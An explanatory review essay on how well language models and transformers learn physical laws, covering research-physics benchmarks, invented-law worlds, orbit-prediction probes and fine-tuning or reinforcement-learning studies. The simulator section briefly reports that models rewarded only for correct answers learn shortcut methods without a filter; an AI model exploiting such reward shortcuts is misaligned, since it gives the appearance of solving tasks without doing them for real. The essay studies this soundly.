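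In one example, the solver must find the Page time of a black string, a kind of stretched black hole. The Page time is when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. A published paper contains a similar calculation in five dimensions, but the new problem is in four, so the solver has to adapt the equations and then solve them numerically, taking care at the end points, where they break down. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to solve the new problem.

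The team tested five agents, which are language models that can carry out a task on their own by writing and running programs. Each agent attempted every problem once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

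With web search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the problems for an average of $2.33 each. The only one it missed requires finding the equation behind a curve in a figure. No other agent solved it either, and the team admit that the intended solution involves some wordplay.

At first, Astra seemed to have got several more problems wrong. But when the team went back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and once these were corrected, Astra's answers were right. The same thing had happened in the Yale audit. Some specialists had used AI tools while working on their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that solutions leaked into a model's training data. But a model that had learned a specialist's solution would probably have repeated its errors, so Astra probably worked out the answers to at least these problems itself.

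The 98% score is still less exact than it looks, partly because each agent attempted each problem only once. Two problems left a convention open, and the final answer key accepts the conventions the agents chose. The specialists also seem to have rechecked their solutions mainly where an agent disagreed with them, which would miss any mistake they shared with the agent. These flaws could not turn a poor result into a near-perfect one. Chandra and colleagues think their problems are, on average, more advanced than CritPt's, and they too suspect that faulty evaluation explains the lower scores on some other tests.

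### Knowing the literature

Removing web search made little difference, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers. The five agents together solved 177 out of 250 with web search and 174 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce in single runs. Chandra and colleagues think no human could follow the notation in one problem without looking up the black hole paper it comes from. They infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

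This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. A model that can't look up a formula may remember it or derive it. It would have to remember a paper's private notation, but a strong model could derive many of the formulas from more basic physics. Some of the problems also came with key references, which reduced the need to do either. Asking the models to write down formulas from the papers without web access would separate the two explanations.

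The agents in both rounds could run programs, and this may matter more than search. In *PHYRD* (2026), another test of research-level physics, models answered the same problems with and without tools. Four of the five solved more with tools, and two gained about 21 percentage points.

Even a model that had memorised the literature would not necessarily have memorised the answers. Copying the formulas from the five-dimensional paper gives the wrong answer to the black-string problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 made this mistake when they had web access, using formulas that hold only in five dimensions. We would expect this from pattern-matching, because the new problem looks very like the old one but doesn't meet the formulas' conditions. Astra got the right answer. All five agents could look up the same papers, but their scores ranged from 21 to 49, so most of that difference must come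 from how they used the papers.

Astra is therefore very unlikely to have looked up stored answers. Most of the answers are long decimals or number sequences that nobody could guess, and a leak would have to cover nearly all 50 problems to explain the score.

Astra may still have been recombining methods it had seen before. The specialists chose problems that known techniques could solve, so most of the problems belong to the second or third step of transfer, where a known principle appears in a new setting or a new combination. Two go further and change the law by which electric charges act on each other. In one, a charge's motion produces a force on that same charge after a short delay. Astra solved both, although the delay problem's statement gives the new law and much of the method. Chandra and colleagues say that none of the 50 problems requires great originality and that AI agents have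 not yet led to a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

On Kuhn's account, recombining known methods can be physical reasoning, as long as the solver notices when a method no longer applies. Even strong models sometimes fail to notice. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested such models on quantum field theory and found that they rarely used the wrong physics, but some of their remaining mistakes came from giving a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question required.

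Astra's success also doesn't show what textbook problems contributed, since it could have learned most of what it needed for a problem like the black string from research papers and code.

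## Tests of whether a model has the law itself

Remembered formulas help with any problem that obeys the real laws of physics, even an unpublished one. They help much less in an invented world with different laws, so some researchers now test models in such worlds. Others have trained small networks on the motion of planets and checked whether the networks learned the law of gravity.

### A world where force gives speed

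In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang described three unfamiliar worlds to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and left the models to work out the laws. Each trial had four stages:

- Induction: the model reads 10 to 12 everyday observations and proposes rules that explain them all.
- Formulation: it rewrites its rules so that someone else could apply them.
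- Prediction: it uses the rewritten rules to predict what happens in five new situations.
- Review: it looks for mistakes in its earlier answers.

Every stage ran in a new session, where the model saw only the final text of its earlier answers. A trial passed only if the model passed the first three stages, and one wrong prediction failed the trial. Each model had five trials in each world.

In the first world, force is proportional to speed (F = mv). A block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops immediately when they let go. The observations describe effects like these without stating the law. The instructions also forbid words such as "acceleration", "mass" and "friction", so that the vocabulary doesn't lead models to apply standard physics.

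Suppose a stone falls 5 m from rest in the first second. Under Newton's laws, the distance is ½gt², so tripling the time multiplies the distance by nine, and the stone falls 45 m in three seconds. If F = mv, the stone's weight gives it a steady speed. The distance is then vt, so tripling the time only triples it, to 15 m. One of the prediction questions is how much longer a stone takes to fall from a tower twice as tall. It takes twice as long if F = mv, but only √2, or about 1.4, times as long under Newton's laws.

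| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Trials passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Everything decays | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The total for F = mv understates how well the models did. GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five trials, but it failed three because of how it organised its rules, for example by repeating itself or not showing which rules followed from others. Without the requirement on organisation, the models would have passed nine of the 15 trials.

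The model did even better on the predictions, getting all of them right in 14 of the 15 trials. These included three of the four trials in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed the induction stage. Dong Zhang attributes those four failures to Gemini going back to F = ma, but a model using F = ma would have got the predictions wrong. Using a single forbidden word was also enough to fail the induction stage, so some of these failures may have been due to vocabulary.

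### Aristotle's physics

The second world follows Aristotle's physics. Heavy objects fall faster than light ones, a cart stops when nobody is pushing it, and flames rise without being pushed. Models have trained on plenty of text about this theory, but most of it explains why Aristotle was wrong. Dong Zhang attributes most of the failures to models reverting to Newtonian ideas.

Some of the marking was harsh, though. Claude Opus 4.7 was marked down for calling certain bodies "denser", because density was a forbidden concept, and for predicting that a feather would fall straight down in a chamber with no air. The expected answer was that such a chamber cannot exist, as Aristotle believed, but none of the 12 observations mentions a vacuum. A model could give that answer only by recalling Aristotle, and the test isn't supposed to measure memory.

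The answers were also hard to mark consistently. In an earlier round with the same world, reported in the project's public repository, *PhysLit* (dongzhang84, 2026), the two AI judges disagreed on 22 of 60 verdicts, and a human reviewer had to settle the disagreements. Neither AI judge was reliably better. On disputed questions of content, the human reviewer agreed with Claude in 3 of 17 cases for Aristotle's world, but in 10 of 12 for F = mv.

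### A world where everything decays

In the third world, every measured quantity loses 1% of its value each second, so a quantity that starts at x is x × 0.99ᵗ after t seconds. Three of the observations give enough figures to calculate the rate. For example, the swing of a weight on a spring shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

No trial passed. The models made 60 numerical predictions, of which 37 were right. In the other 23, the models correctly predicted whether the quantity would grow or shrink, but not by how much.

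According to Dong Zhang, the usual mistake was to assume that energy loses 1% a second and then work out the measured quantity from that. In one question, a flywheel starts at 200 radians per second. Its speed should fall 1% a second, which leaves it at 200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 73, after 100 seconds. But a flywheel's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so if the energy lost 1% a second, the speed would lose only about half a percent and would still be 200 × 0.99⁵⁰, or 121. A solver who makes this mistake has noticed the new law but combined it with a textbook relation that doesn't belong there. The same mistake would go unnoticed in a question about hot tea, because thermal energy is roughly proportional to absolute temperature, so the tea cools from 400 K to 219 K in a minute either way.

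This is the study's best evidence that familiar physics can lead a model to miscalculate. However, the decaying world has a flaw that may account for some of the errors. Apart from the decay, ordinary mechanics is supposed to hold, so a marble in a circular orbit should speed up as its orbit shrinks. The orbit's radius and the marble's speed therefore can't both fall by 1% a second. The expected answer applies the loss to the radius, which falls from 1 m to 0.55 m in a minute. But another observation describes a sliding ball that slows down, and a solver might reasonably assume that the marble loses its sideways motion in the same way. The marble's angular momentum, which is proportional to √r, would then fall by 1% a second, and the radius would fall by about 2% a second, reaching 0.30 m after a minute.

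The score of zero is also partly due to the strict pass rule. If a model has a 37 in 60 chance of getting each numerical prediction right, it will get all four in a trial right only about 14% of the time, or in about two trials out of 15. One trial passed the prediction stage, but it had already failed the two earlier stages.

The models were poor at finding their own mistakes. Across the three worlds, 30 trials contained an error in the first three stages, and in 22 of those the model's review found no error. Some of Mason and Singh's professors corrected themselves when asked to think again. The comparison is a little unfair, since some of the models' errors counted as errors only under marking criteria the models were never given.

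Five trials per model in each world are too few to rank the three models or give a reliable failure rate. They do show that the models could predict correctly in a world with one simple changed law, but were much less accurate when a single strange rule had to cover pendulums, tea, flywheels and orbits.

### When the problem states the law

Textbook chapters state a law, and students work out its consequences in the homework problems, so homework doesn't train anyone to discover laws. A fairer test of what homework teaches would give the model a changed law and have it work out only the consequences. The prediction stage for F = mv is close to such a test, because by then each model was working from rules it had already written down.

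In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to suppose that the gravitational constant is twice its real value, and to say which would land first after falling 100 m in a vacuum, a 1 kg iron ball or a 1 kg feather. Many of the models did well on counterfactual physics but none was perfect, and Pei and colleagues conclude that the models' understanding is brittle.

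The question is a poor test, because the ball and the feather land together whatever the strength of gravity. A model that ignored the change and gave the usual textbook answer would be right. A better question would ask how long the fall takes, which is about 4.5 seconds with ordinary gravity and 3.2 seconds with double. Claude Opus 4.1 also marked all the answers, including its own.

GPT-6 Astra provides better evidence. It solved both unpublished research problems that changed the law for electric charges. Two problems are too few to measure reliability, but they are far harder than a question about a falling feather. Together with the F = mv predictions, these solutions are evidence against the idea that models can only give the usual textbook answer when the law changes. They don't help test Kuhn's account, because that would require giving models the same changed-law problems with and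 without worked examples.

### Finding a law by experiment

Several newer tests let the model run experiments in a simulated world. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes one of them, NewtonBench, which alters laws from 12 areas of physics and presents each law alone or inside a system whose other equations the model already has.

Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *DiscoverPhysics* that the best models found about 30% of the laws in NewtonBench's complex tasks, and about half as many when the measurements contained a little noise. They object that NewtonBench's altered laws keep the general form of the real ones, so they built 22 stranger worlds. In each, the model places particles, watches how they move, and then submits an explanation and a program that predicts their motion. The instructions include a warning that the laws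 may differ from ours.

*EvoSCM* (2026) lists some of these worlds. In one, attraction weakens as 1/r instead of 1/r². A circular orbit then requires v²/r = k/r, where k is a constant, so every planet moves at the same speed, √k, at any distance from the sun. Real planets move more slowly the further they are from the sun. In another world, attraction follows 1/r at long range and 1/r² at short range, so a model that experiments only at long range will miss the short-range part of the law.

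The best of the 11 models that Wiemann and colleagues tested passed in about half of the worlds. To pass, a model had to make accurate predictions and give an explanation that another AI model judged to be good. The models did worst when a world had hidden features, such as invisible particles. The model with the most accurate predictions didn't give the best explanations, so a model can predict motion well without identifying what causes it.

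Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, made the task harder by not telling the models there was anything to find. They put 12 models in a simulated room of balls and boxes and let them explore. In one room, a force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object briefly pauses the force. GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start moving again, dropped its planned test, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and continued with its plan.

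Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in rooms with altered laws, and the other 11 models made none. When the researchers told Astra to look for a law and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%. That is an increase from 7 of 42 runs to 12 of 42, which could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 scored zero even though it identified the right law in 16.7% of its runs, almost as often as Astra, because none of its reports met the judge's standard of experimental support.

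A good physics student might also do badly in such a room, and Yang and colleagues report no human scores. The task requires curiosity and careful experiments, and students get little practice in either from homework, so a low score is weak evidence that a model can't use a law it knows.

### A network that learned orbits

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling stones. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

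They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star. The network had 109 million parameters, and its only task was to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) was above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stayed where it was.

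To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues developed a test called an inductive bias probe. A few examples are usually consistent with many different rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of these rules rather than others. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should prefer rules that depend on a planet's state, meaning the masses, relative positions and velocities that determine its motion. The probe works as follows:

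1. Take 100 points from different orbits and label each with a number calculated from the planet's state at that point.
2. Repeat this with a different calculation each time, to make 100 small datasets.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Give all 100 copies the same new orbits and compare their answers.

The probe measures how far apart the answers for two orbits x and x′ are by averaging (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))² over all the datasets, where m_D(x) is the answer for orbit x from the copy trained on dataset D. The average should be small when the orbits are in similar states and large when their states are very different. For comparison, the researchers calculated the same averages for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

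The network's averages did not match the oracle's. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity on each planet. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but one of the formulas the program found was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and three of the formulas didn't include r. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the oracle's predictions.

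A search like this always returns some formula, so the cosines in its results don't show that the network had learned a law containing them. But the search returned a different formula for each sample, which suggests that the predictions followed no simple law and still supports the main finding.

One objection is that the network had less information about the planets' masses than the oracle did. In these simulations, the force on a planet depends on its mass but its orbit doesn't, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall together. The oracle was given the masses, while the network could learn them only from the two force values it received for each test system. Two other results weaken this objection. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1, which removes the effect of its mass. They also trained a network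 on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal both masses, and the search again returned a nonsensical formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

A network can do poorly on the probe and still have learned something it can reuse, as another experiment from the same paper shows. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they then fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. It had learned enough about the board to do the task it was trained on. The training also helped with other tasks. A trained transformer could learn to identify which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an untrained one, even though it did no better on the probe.

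### Language models and unlabelled forces

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but called the forces "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor.

The problem is easy for anyone who thinks of gravity. In the paper's example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance from the sun is 728.3, so the product of the two is 0.0212. The product is also 0.0212 for the next known outcome, as an inverse-square law requires. At the last position the squared distance is 656.5, so the missing outcome must be about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

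These models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they probably failed to see that it applied. On Kuhn's account, seeing that a law applies is a large part of knowing physics. The ten sample values may even have made this harder, since *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) finds that examples in a prompt can stop a model from recalling the formula behind them. But Vafa and colleagues used only five solar systems, and the models they tested were from 2025, so their test doesn't show how newer models would do.

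### What made forces appear

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed to learn about forces. They found that it could learn about them when three assumptions were built into the network or its training.

One assumption the network needs is that nearby positions are alike. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, much as a language model treats words. Before training, it represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than any other two. Training only partly fixed this. When Liu and colleagues tried to predict the coordinates from the network's representation of these symbols, they got an R² of 0.86. A network with such an imprecise representation of position can't calculate distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on the square of the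 distance. Using fewer intervals helps, as does giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

With ordinary numbers, small errors build up as the network predicts one position after another, so the predicted planet may fall into the sun or fly off into space. Adding random noise to past positions during training makes the network better at recovering from such errors. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers predicted orbits better than those that used symbols.

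Even with both changes, the network got better at modeling orbits as Kepler did, by their elliptical shape, rather than as Newton did, by the force. When Liu and colleagues gave it 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When they gave it only the two latest positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the shape less well (about 0.9).

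The reason is that under Newton's laws, two positions are nearly enough to calculate the next one. If the time step Δt is short, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is the position and a the acceleration due to gravity. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its speed and acceleration are also 1, with a time step of 0.2. It was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0). If it kept going in a straight line, it would next be at (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which brings it to (0.9799, 0.1987). The exact position is (0.9801, 0.1987). A network that sees only two positions has to work out that pull to predict well, whereas one that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and follow it round.

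The force was therefore partly built into the task. Liu and colleagues tried a history of two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need only two. They also used a sun of the same strength for every orbit. In the data that Vafa's team used, the star's mass varied by a factor of ten, and a network given only two positions couldn't have worked it out. Liu and colleagues could read the force off their network's internal activity, but that doesn't show that the network would use it on a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe tests. They did establish that an ordinary transformer can represent forces when no easier method works.

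The longer history gave better predictions. An ellipse correctly describes a single planet's orbit, so training for accuracy didn't push the network to learn the force behind it. The advantage of Newton's law is that it still holds when conditions change, such as when a second heavy planet comes close and the orbit is no longer an ellipse.

### From orbits to textbooks

These orbit networks trained only on lists of positions, so they had to learn the law of gravity from coordinates. A textbook states the law, names the forces, and applies both in many worked solutions, so the networks' failure isn't evidence that a language model can't learn Newton's laws from text. Some of the technical causes of the failure may not apply to language models either, although Liu and colleagues think the trouble with neighbouring positions could affect any model that breaks its input into separate symbols.

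A network can predict almost perfectly on the task it was trained for without learning a law it can use elsewhere, particularly if an easier method works just as well on that task. It is therefore risky to judge what a model has learned from textbook problems by giving it more of the same problems. A different test could start with a model trained only on finding speeds, as in problem A, the block on the smooth incline. Researchers would fine-tune it on a handful of questions about the forces on the block, then check whether its other answers about forces obeyed Newton's second law.

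## What training on problems changes

The most direct way to find out what textbook problems contribute would be to pretrain two large models whose training text differed only in whether it included such problems. Training at that scale is too expensive for most researchers. Some instead train a small network from scratch on nothing but problems. Others train an existing model further on a set of problems and compare it with the original. This second kind of experiment can measure the effect of the extra training, but not where the model got the skills it already had.

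### A network that saw only word problems

Ye and colleagues trained their small network from scratch because nobody knows how many near-copies of a test question are in an existing model's training data. GSM8K's training set of about 7,500 problems was far too small for this, so they wrote a program to generate more.

The program first chooses some things that contain other things, such as schools, classrooms and backpacks. It makes most quantities depend on a few others, turns each dependency into a sentence, shuffles the sentences and asks about one quantity. Here is a short example, in more natural English than the original:

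- Each dance studio has 17 school daypacks.
- Each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks.
- The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers.
- The number of school daypacks in each film studio is 12 more than the sum of its messenger backpacks and Central High's film studios.

The solver has to work out how many backpacks Central High has. The school has 17 + 13 = 30 film studios, and each contains 12 + 13 + 30 = 55 school daypacks and 13 messenger backpacks. That makes 55 + 13 = 68 backpacks per studio and 30 × 68 = 2,040 in total. To keep the numbers small, the researchers used arithmetic that starts again from 0 at 23, so the expected answer is 16, the remainder when 2,040 is divided by 23. The full problem also has two sentences about another school, which the solver doesn't need.

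One version of the network trained on problems that took up to 21 operations. It then solved 99% of new problems with 21 operations, 94% with 28 and 83% with 32. A program checked every step and the answer. The researchers reserved about a quarter of the possible solution structures for testing, so the network could not have copied a solution and changed the numbers.

The network left out nearly every unnecessary calculation, which suggests that it computed which quantities it needed before it started writing. To check this, the researchers froze the network and trained a small classifier on its internal activity at the end of each question. The classifier was 99.6% accurate at predicting whether a quantity was needed in problems with 21 operations, and 95.5% accurate in problems with 32. It was much less accurate on a network with random parameters. When the network calculated an unnecessary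 quantity, the classifier had usually labelled that quantity as needed before the network wrote anything.

In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the problems gibberish and pointed out that nearly every sentence follows one template. The researchers had estimated that problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution structures, but he calculated that this is only about four choices per operation. He also objected that, in the world of these problems, seven children with 20 cookies each have two cookies altogether. In his view, a network trained only on such sentences is not a language model, and longer problems of the same kind are a weak test of generalisation. He accepted the finding about unnecessary steps and found it rather interesting.

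The paper's 2025 conference version addresses some of these points without naming Davis. Ye and colleagues write that their conclusions would hold if the arithmetic started again at 2,003 instead of 23, and that they chose a small number so that arithmetic mistakes would not look like failures of reasoning. They kept the test problems about as long as the training problems and lengthened only the chain of necessary steps, whereas Davis had assumed that the harder problems simply had more sentences. The researchers concede that their data may be very different from what current language models train on.

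Davis is right about the language, and the experiment provides little evidence about how a model reads an ordinary word problem. But it is good evidence for the narrower claim that practice on problems can teach a network a procedure that works on combinations it has never seen, as the argument from variety predicts.

Every sentence in the experiment already contains an equation, which is a limitation for physics that Davis didn't need to raise. In Problem A, by contrast, a block slides down a smooth incline, and the solver has to supply mgh = ½mv². The network never had to choose a principle, so it learned only to derive the answer, which is the second half of physical reasoning.

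### Exercises in quantum field theory

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an existing 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 1,000 short exercises in quantum field theory, which describes particles as disturbances in fields. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the exercises, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-5 could solve. The model being trained had to give each answer as a small program, which the researchers ran on several inputs, comparing its outputs with those of a reference program. This method avoids rejecting a correct answer because it is written in a different form, as PHYBench's marking program did.

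One copy of the model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and another by reinforcement learning with checked answers. Neither was trained on any of the human-written test problems, which included 480 from textbooks, exercise books and university courses, 333 from physics manuscripts posted online, and a private set called TPBench.

| Test (average accuracy over five attempts) | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
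|---|---|---|---|
| New easy exercises | 39.4% | 58.4% | 54.1% |
| New medium exercises | 26.7% | 45.4% | 43.2% |
| New hard exercises | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Textbook and course problems | 8.8% | 10.1% | 14.4% |
| Problems from manuscripts | 19.1% | 19.5% | 25.0% |
| TPBench | 25.7% | 29.0% | 31.4% |

On the 480 textbook and course problems, reinforcement learning raised the average number solved from about 42 to 69, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to about 48. These gains on human-written problems were much smaller than the gains on new exercises from the same generator. The model may have trained on the textbooks earlier, but that probably doesn't explain the gains, because reinforcement learning raised its score on the private test by almost exactly as much.

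Woodward and colleagues then had a language model classify the mistakes in wrong solutions. They used the 20 exercises on which reinforcement learning improved results most, with 100 attempts at each. Wrong attempts fell from 1,378 to 480. Factual mistakes, such as saying that the square of a certain matrix is −1 when it is 1, fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per wrong attempt. Mathematical and logical mistakes stayed about as common per wrong attempt.

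This result is surprising because the reward depends only on whether the model's answer is right and supplies no facts. The model had probably learned many of these facts earlier and now recalled them more reliably. However, the "factual" category also includes misreading the question and contradicting an earlier step, so some of the improvement may be in reading or keeping track of earlier steps. If recall accounts for most of the gain, training improved the model's use of what it had already learned more than its reasoning.

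The model still solved almost none of the hard exercises, which have several parts and give little guidance. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on a newer model with 4 billion parameters and had trouble improving it at all. They suspect its developers had already gotten most of the performance they could from a model that size.

### Problems made by a simulator

Woodward and colleagues' exercises came from a language model that had itself learned from textbooks. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, got theirs from a physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move. Their method, Sim2Reason, works in four stages:

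1. A program builds a scene by connecting parts such as blocks, pulleys and slopes in ways that make physical sense.
2. The engine calculates the motion and records quantities such as speeds and tensions.
3. The program describes the scene in English, picks an object, a quantity and a time, and asks for the value.
4. A filter removes questions that a solver could answer by a shortcut.

The filter matters most here. Suppose a block rests on a movable wedge. A solver might treat the two as one object of mass M + m and still get the right number on some questions by luck. To catch such cases, the program removes one part of the scene, or glues a joint so that two parts move together, and runs the engine again. If the answer stays the same, it discards the question, which happens to about 15% of questions.

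The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning on about 6,400 questions, rewarding any answer within 5% of the engine's value. They then tested the models on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.1% | 20.5% |
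| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-30B (trained for half as long) | 35.6% | 40.0% |

The improvement is 5 to 10 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, but 4.3 to 7.5 in the detailed results. With 77 problems, a gain of 4.4 points is only three or four problems. But all five models improved, and their scores also rose by 2 to 8 points on 512 mechanics problems from an Indian textbook.

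The model got one Olympiad problem wrong before training and right afterward. If you can throw a ball in any direction at speed v₀, you can hit every point below the curve z = z₀ − kx², and the task is to find z₀ and k. Before training, the model's solution gave this curve the same shape as the path of a ball thrown at 45°, which gives k = g/v₀². This is wrong because the curve is the outer edge of all the possible paths, and no single throw follows it. After training, the solution used two points on the edge. A ball thrown straight up reaches z₀ = v₀²/2g, and the longest throw lands at x = v₀²/g. Setting z = 0 at that distance gives the correct value, k = g/(2v₀²). The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often training corrected the physics.

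A comparison using the smallest model is more informative. Training raised its Olympiad score from 5.7% to 13.2% with the shortcut filter, but only to 7.1% without it. This supports the worry that a model rewarded only for correct answers will learn any method that produces them, including shortcuts, and ordinary textbooks have no filter to prevent this.

But some of the improvement was not specific to physics. When the same small model trained on 17,000 mathematics problems instead, it scored 10.0% on the Olympiad problems, a gain more than half as large as the one from the simulator. The 32B model also improved by 4.4 points on a mathematics test after training on the simulator. Much of what these models learned may therefore be how to complete a long calculation.

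Training on simulated scenes worked about as well as training on textbook problems. P1, another model of about 30 billion parameters, was trained on more than 5,000 problems from olympiads and textbooks and scored 38.6%, against 40.0% for the model trained on simulated scenes. The difference is about one problem, and the two teams used different training methods. Still, a few thousand generated questions apparently helped about as much, so textbook problems may offer nothing that other physics problems lack.

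### Copying solutions or earning rewards

Supervised fine-tuning did badly in the simulator study. The researchers collected 200,000 questions with correct solutions from OpenAI models and trained the 32B model to reproduce them. Its score on the generated questions rose by 2 points, but its Olympiad score fell from 19.8% to 15.9%.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) reports this kind of contrast between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In one experiment, models had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule, while supervised fine-tuning made it worse. The study also found that some supervised fine-tuning was useful before reinforcement learning, because it taught the model to answer in the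 right format.

The physics results mostly support the slogan, but both halves of it are too strong. Woodward and colleagues' model gained almost 19 points on medium exercises after fine-tuning only on easy ones, and memorised solutions can't explain that. It also gained 3.3 points on the private test.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the methods themselves. The fine-tuned models learned to copy solutions written by other models, and the style of those solutions may not have suited them. In the quantum field theory study, the fine-tuned model's score on easy exercises ranged from 47% to 58% depending on which model served as its teacher. The best teacher was the one that solved the fewest exercises itself. The researchers think its solutions were closest in style to the student's own. The fine-tuned model also corrected itself less often than before, while the one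 trained with rewards corrected itself more often on attempts that ended up right.

Reinforcement learning can teach shortcuts too, as it apparently did in Zhong and colleagues' experiments with questions about characters' beliefs.

A safer conclusion is that copying solutions ties a model more closely to the problems and style of its training data, while rewarding its own correct attempts disturbs its other skills less. But a model can be rewarded only for solutions it produces, which leaves open what happens when it never produces a correct one.

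### When a familiar formula stops working

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who also created the atmospheric science test, collected 72 cases in which a standard formula works only under certain conditions. For each case, *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* includes pairs of problems that differ in one condition, so that the formula works in one problem and fails in the other.

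For example, a small increase in carbon dioxide from 280 parts per million warms the Earth's surface and lower atmosphere by an amount nearly proportional to the increase. At 290 parts per million, a proportional rule gives about 0.19 watts per square metre, and so does the more accurate formula, 5.35 × ln(C/280), where C is the new concentration. For a doubling to 560, however, the proportional rule gives 5.35 and the formula gives 3.71.

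Open models scored 13 to 57 points lower on problems where the standard formula didn't apply. Between a third and two thirds of their wrong answers were within 2% of what that formula gives, so the models were often using it anyway. Telling them it didn't apply, without giving the right formula, recovered less than 9 points. Giving them the right formula removed most of the gap.

The researchers then ran two training studies. In the first, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on 190 atmospheric science problems from textbooks and on versions of them with new numbers. Its accuracy rose by about 24 points on other problems of the same kind, and by 19 points on 131 problems from hydrology, soil science, environmental chemistry and ecology. When the researchers rewarded the model at random instead, scores changed by no more than 4 points, so the model was learning from the correct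 answers. However, it had to write a program for each problem, and some of the gain may come from getting better at writing programs that work.

The second study looked at which formulas a model could learn to use. Before training, the researchers had Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B try many times to solve each problem that ruled out the standard formula. In 19 cases across the two models, the untrained model never got the problem right, and reinforcement learning taught it to solve only three of them. Another 200 training steps on eight cases that Qwen3-8B had failed to learn taught it none of them.

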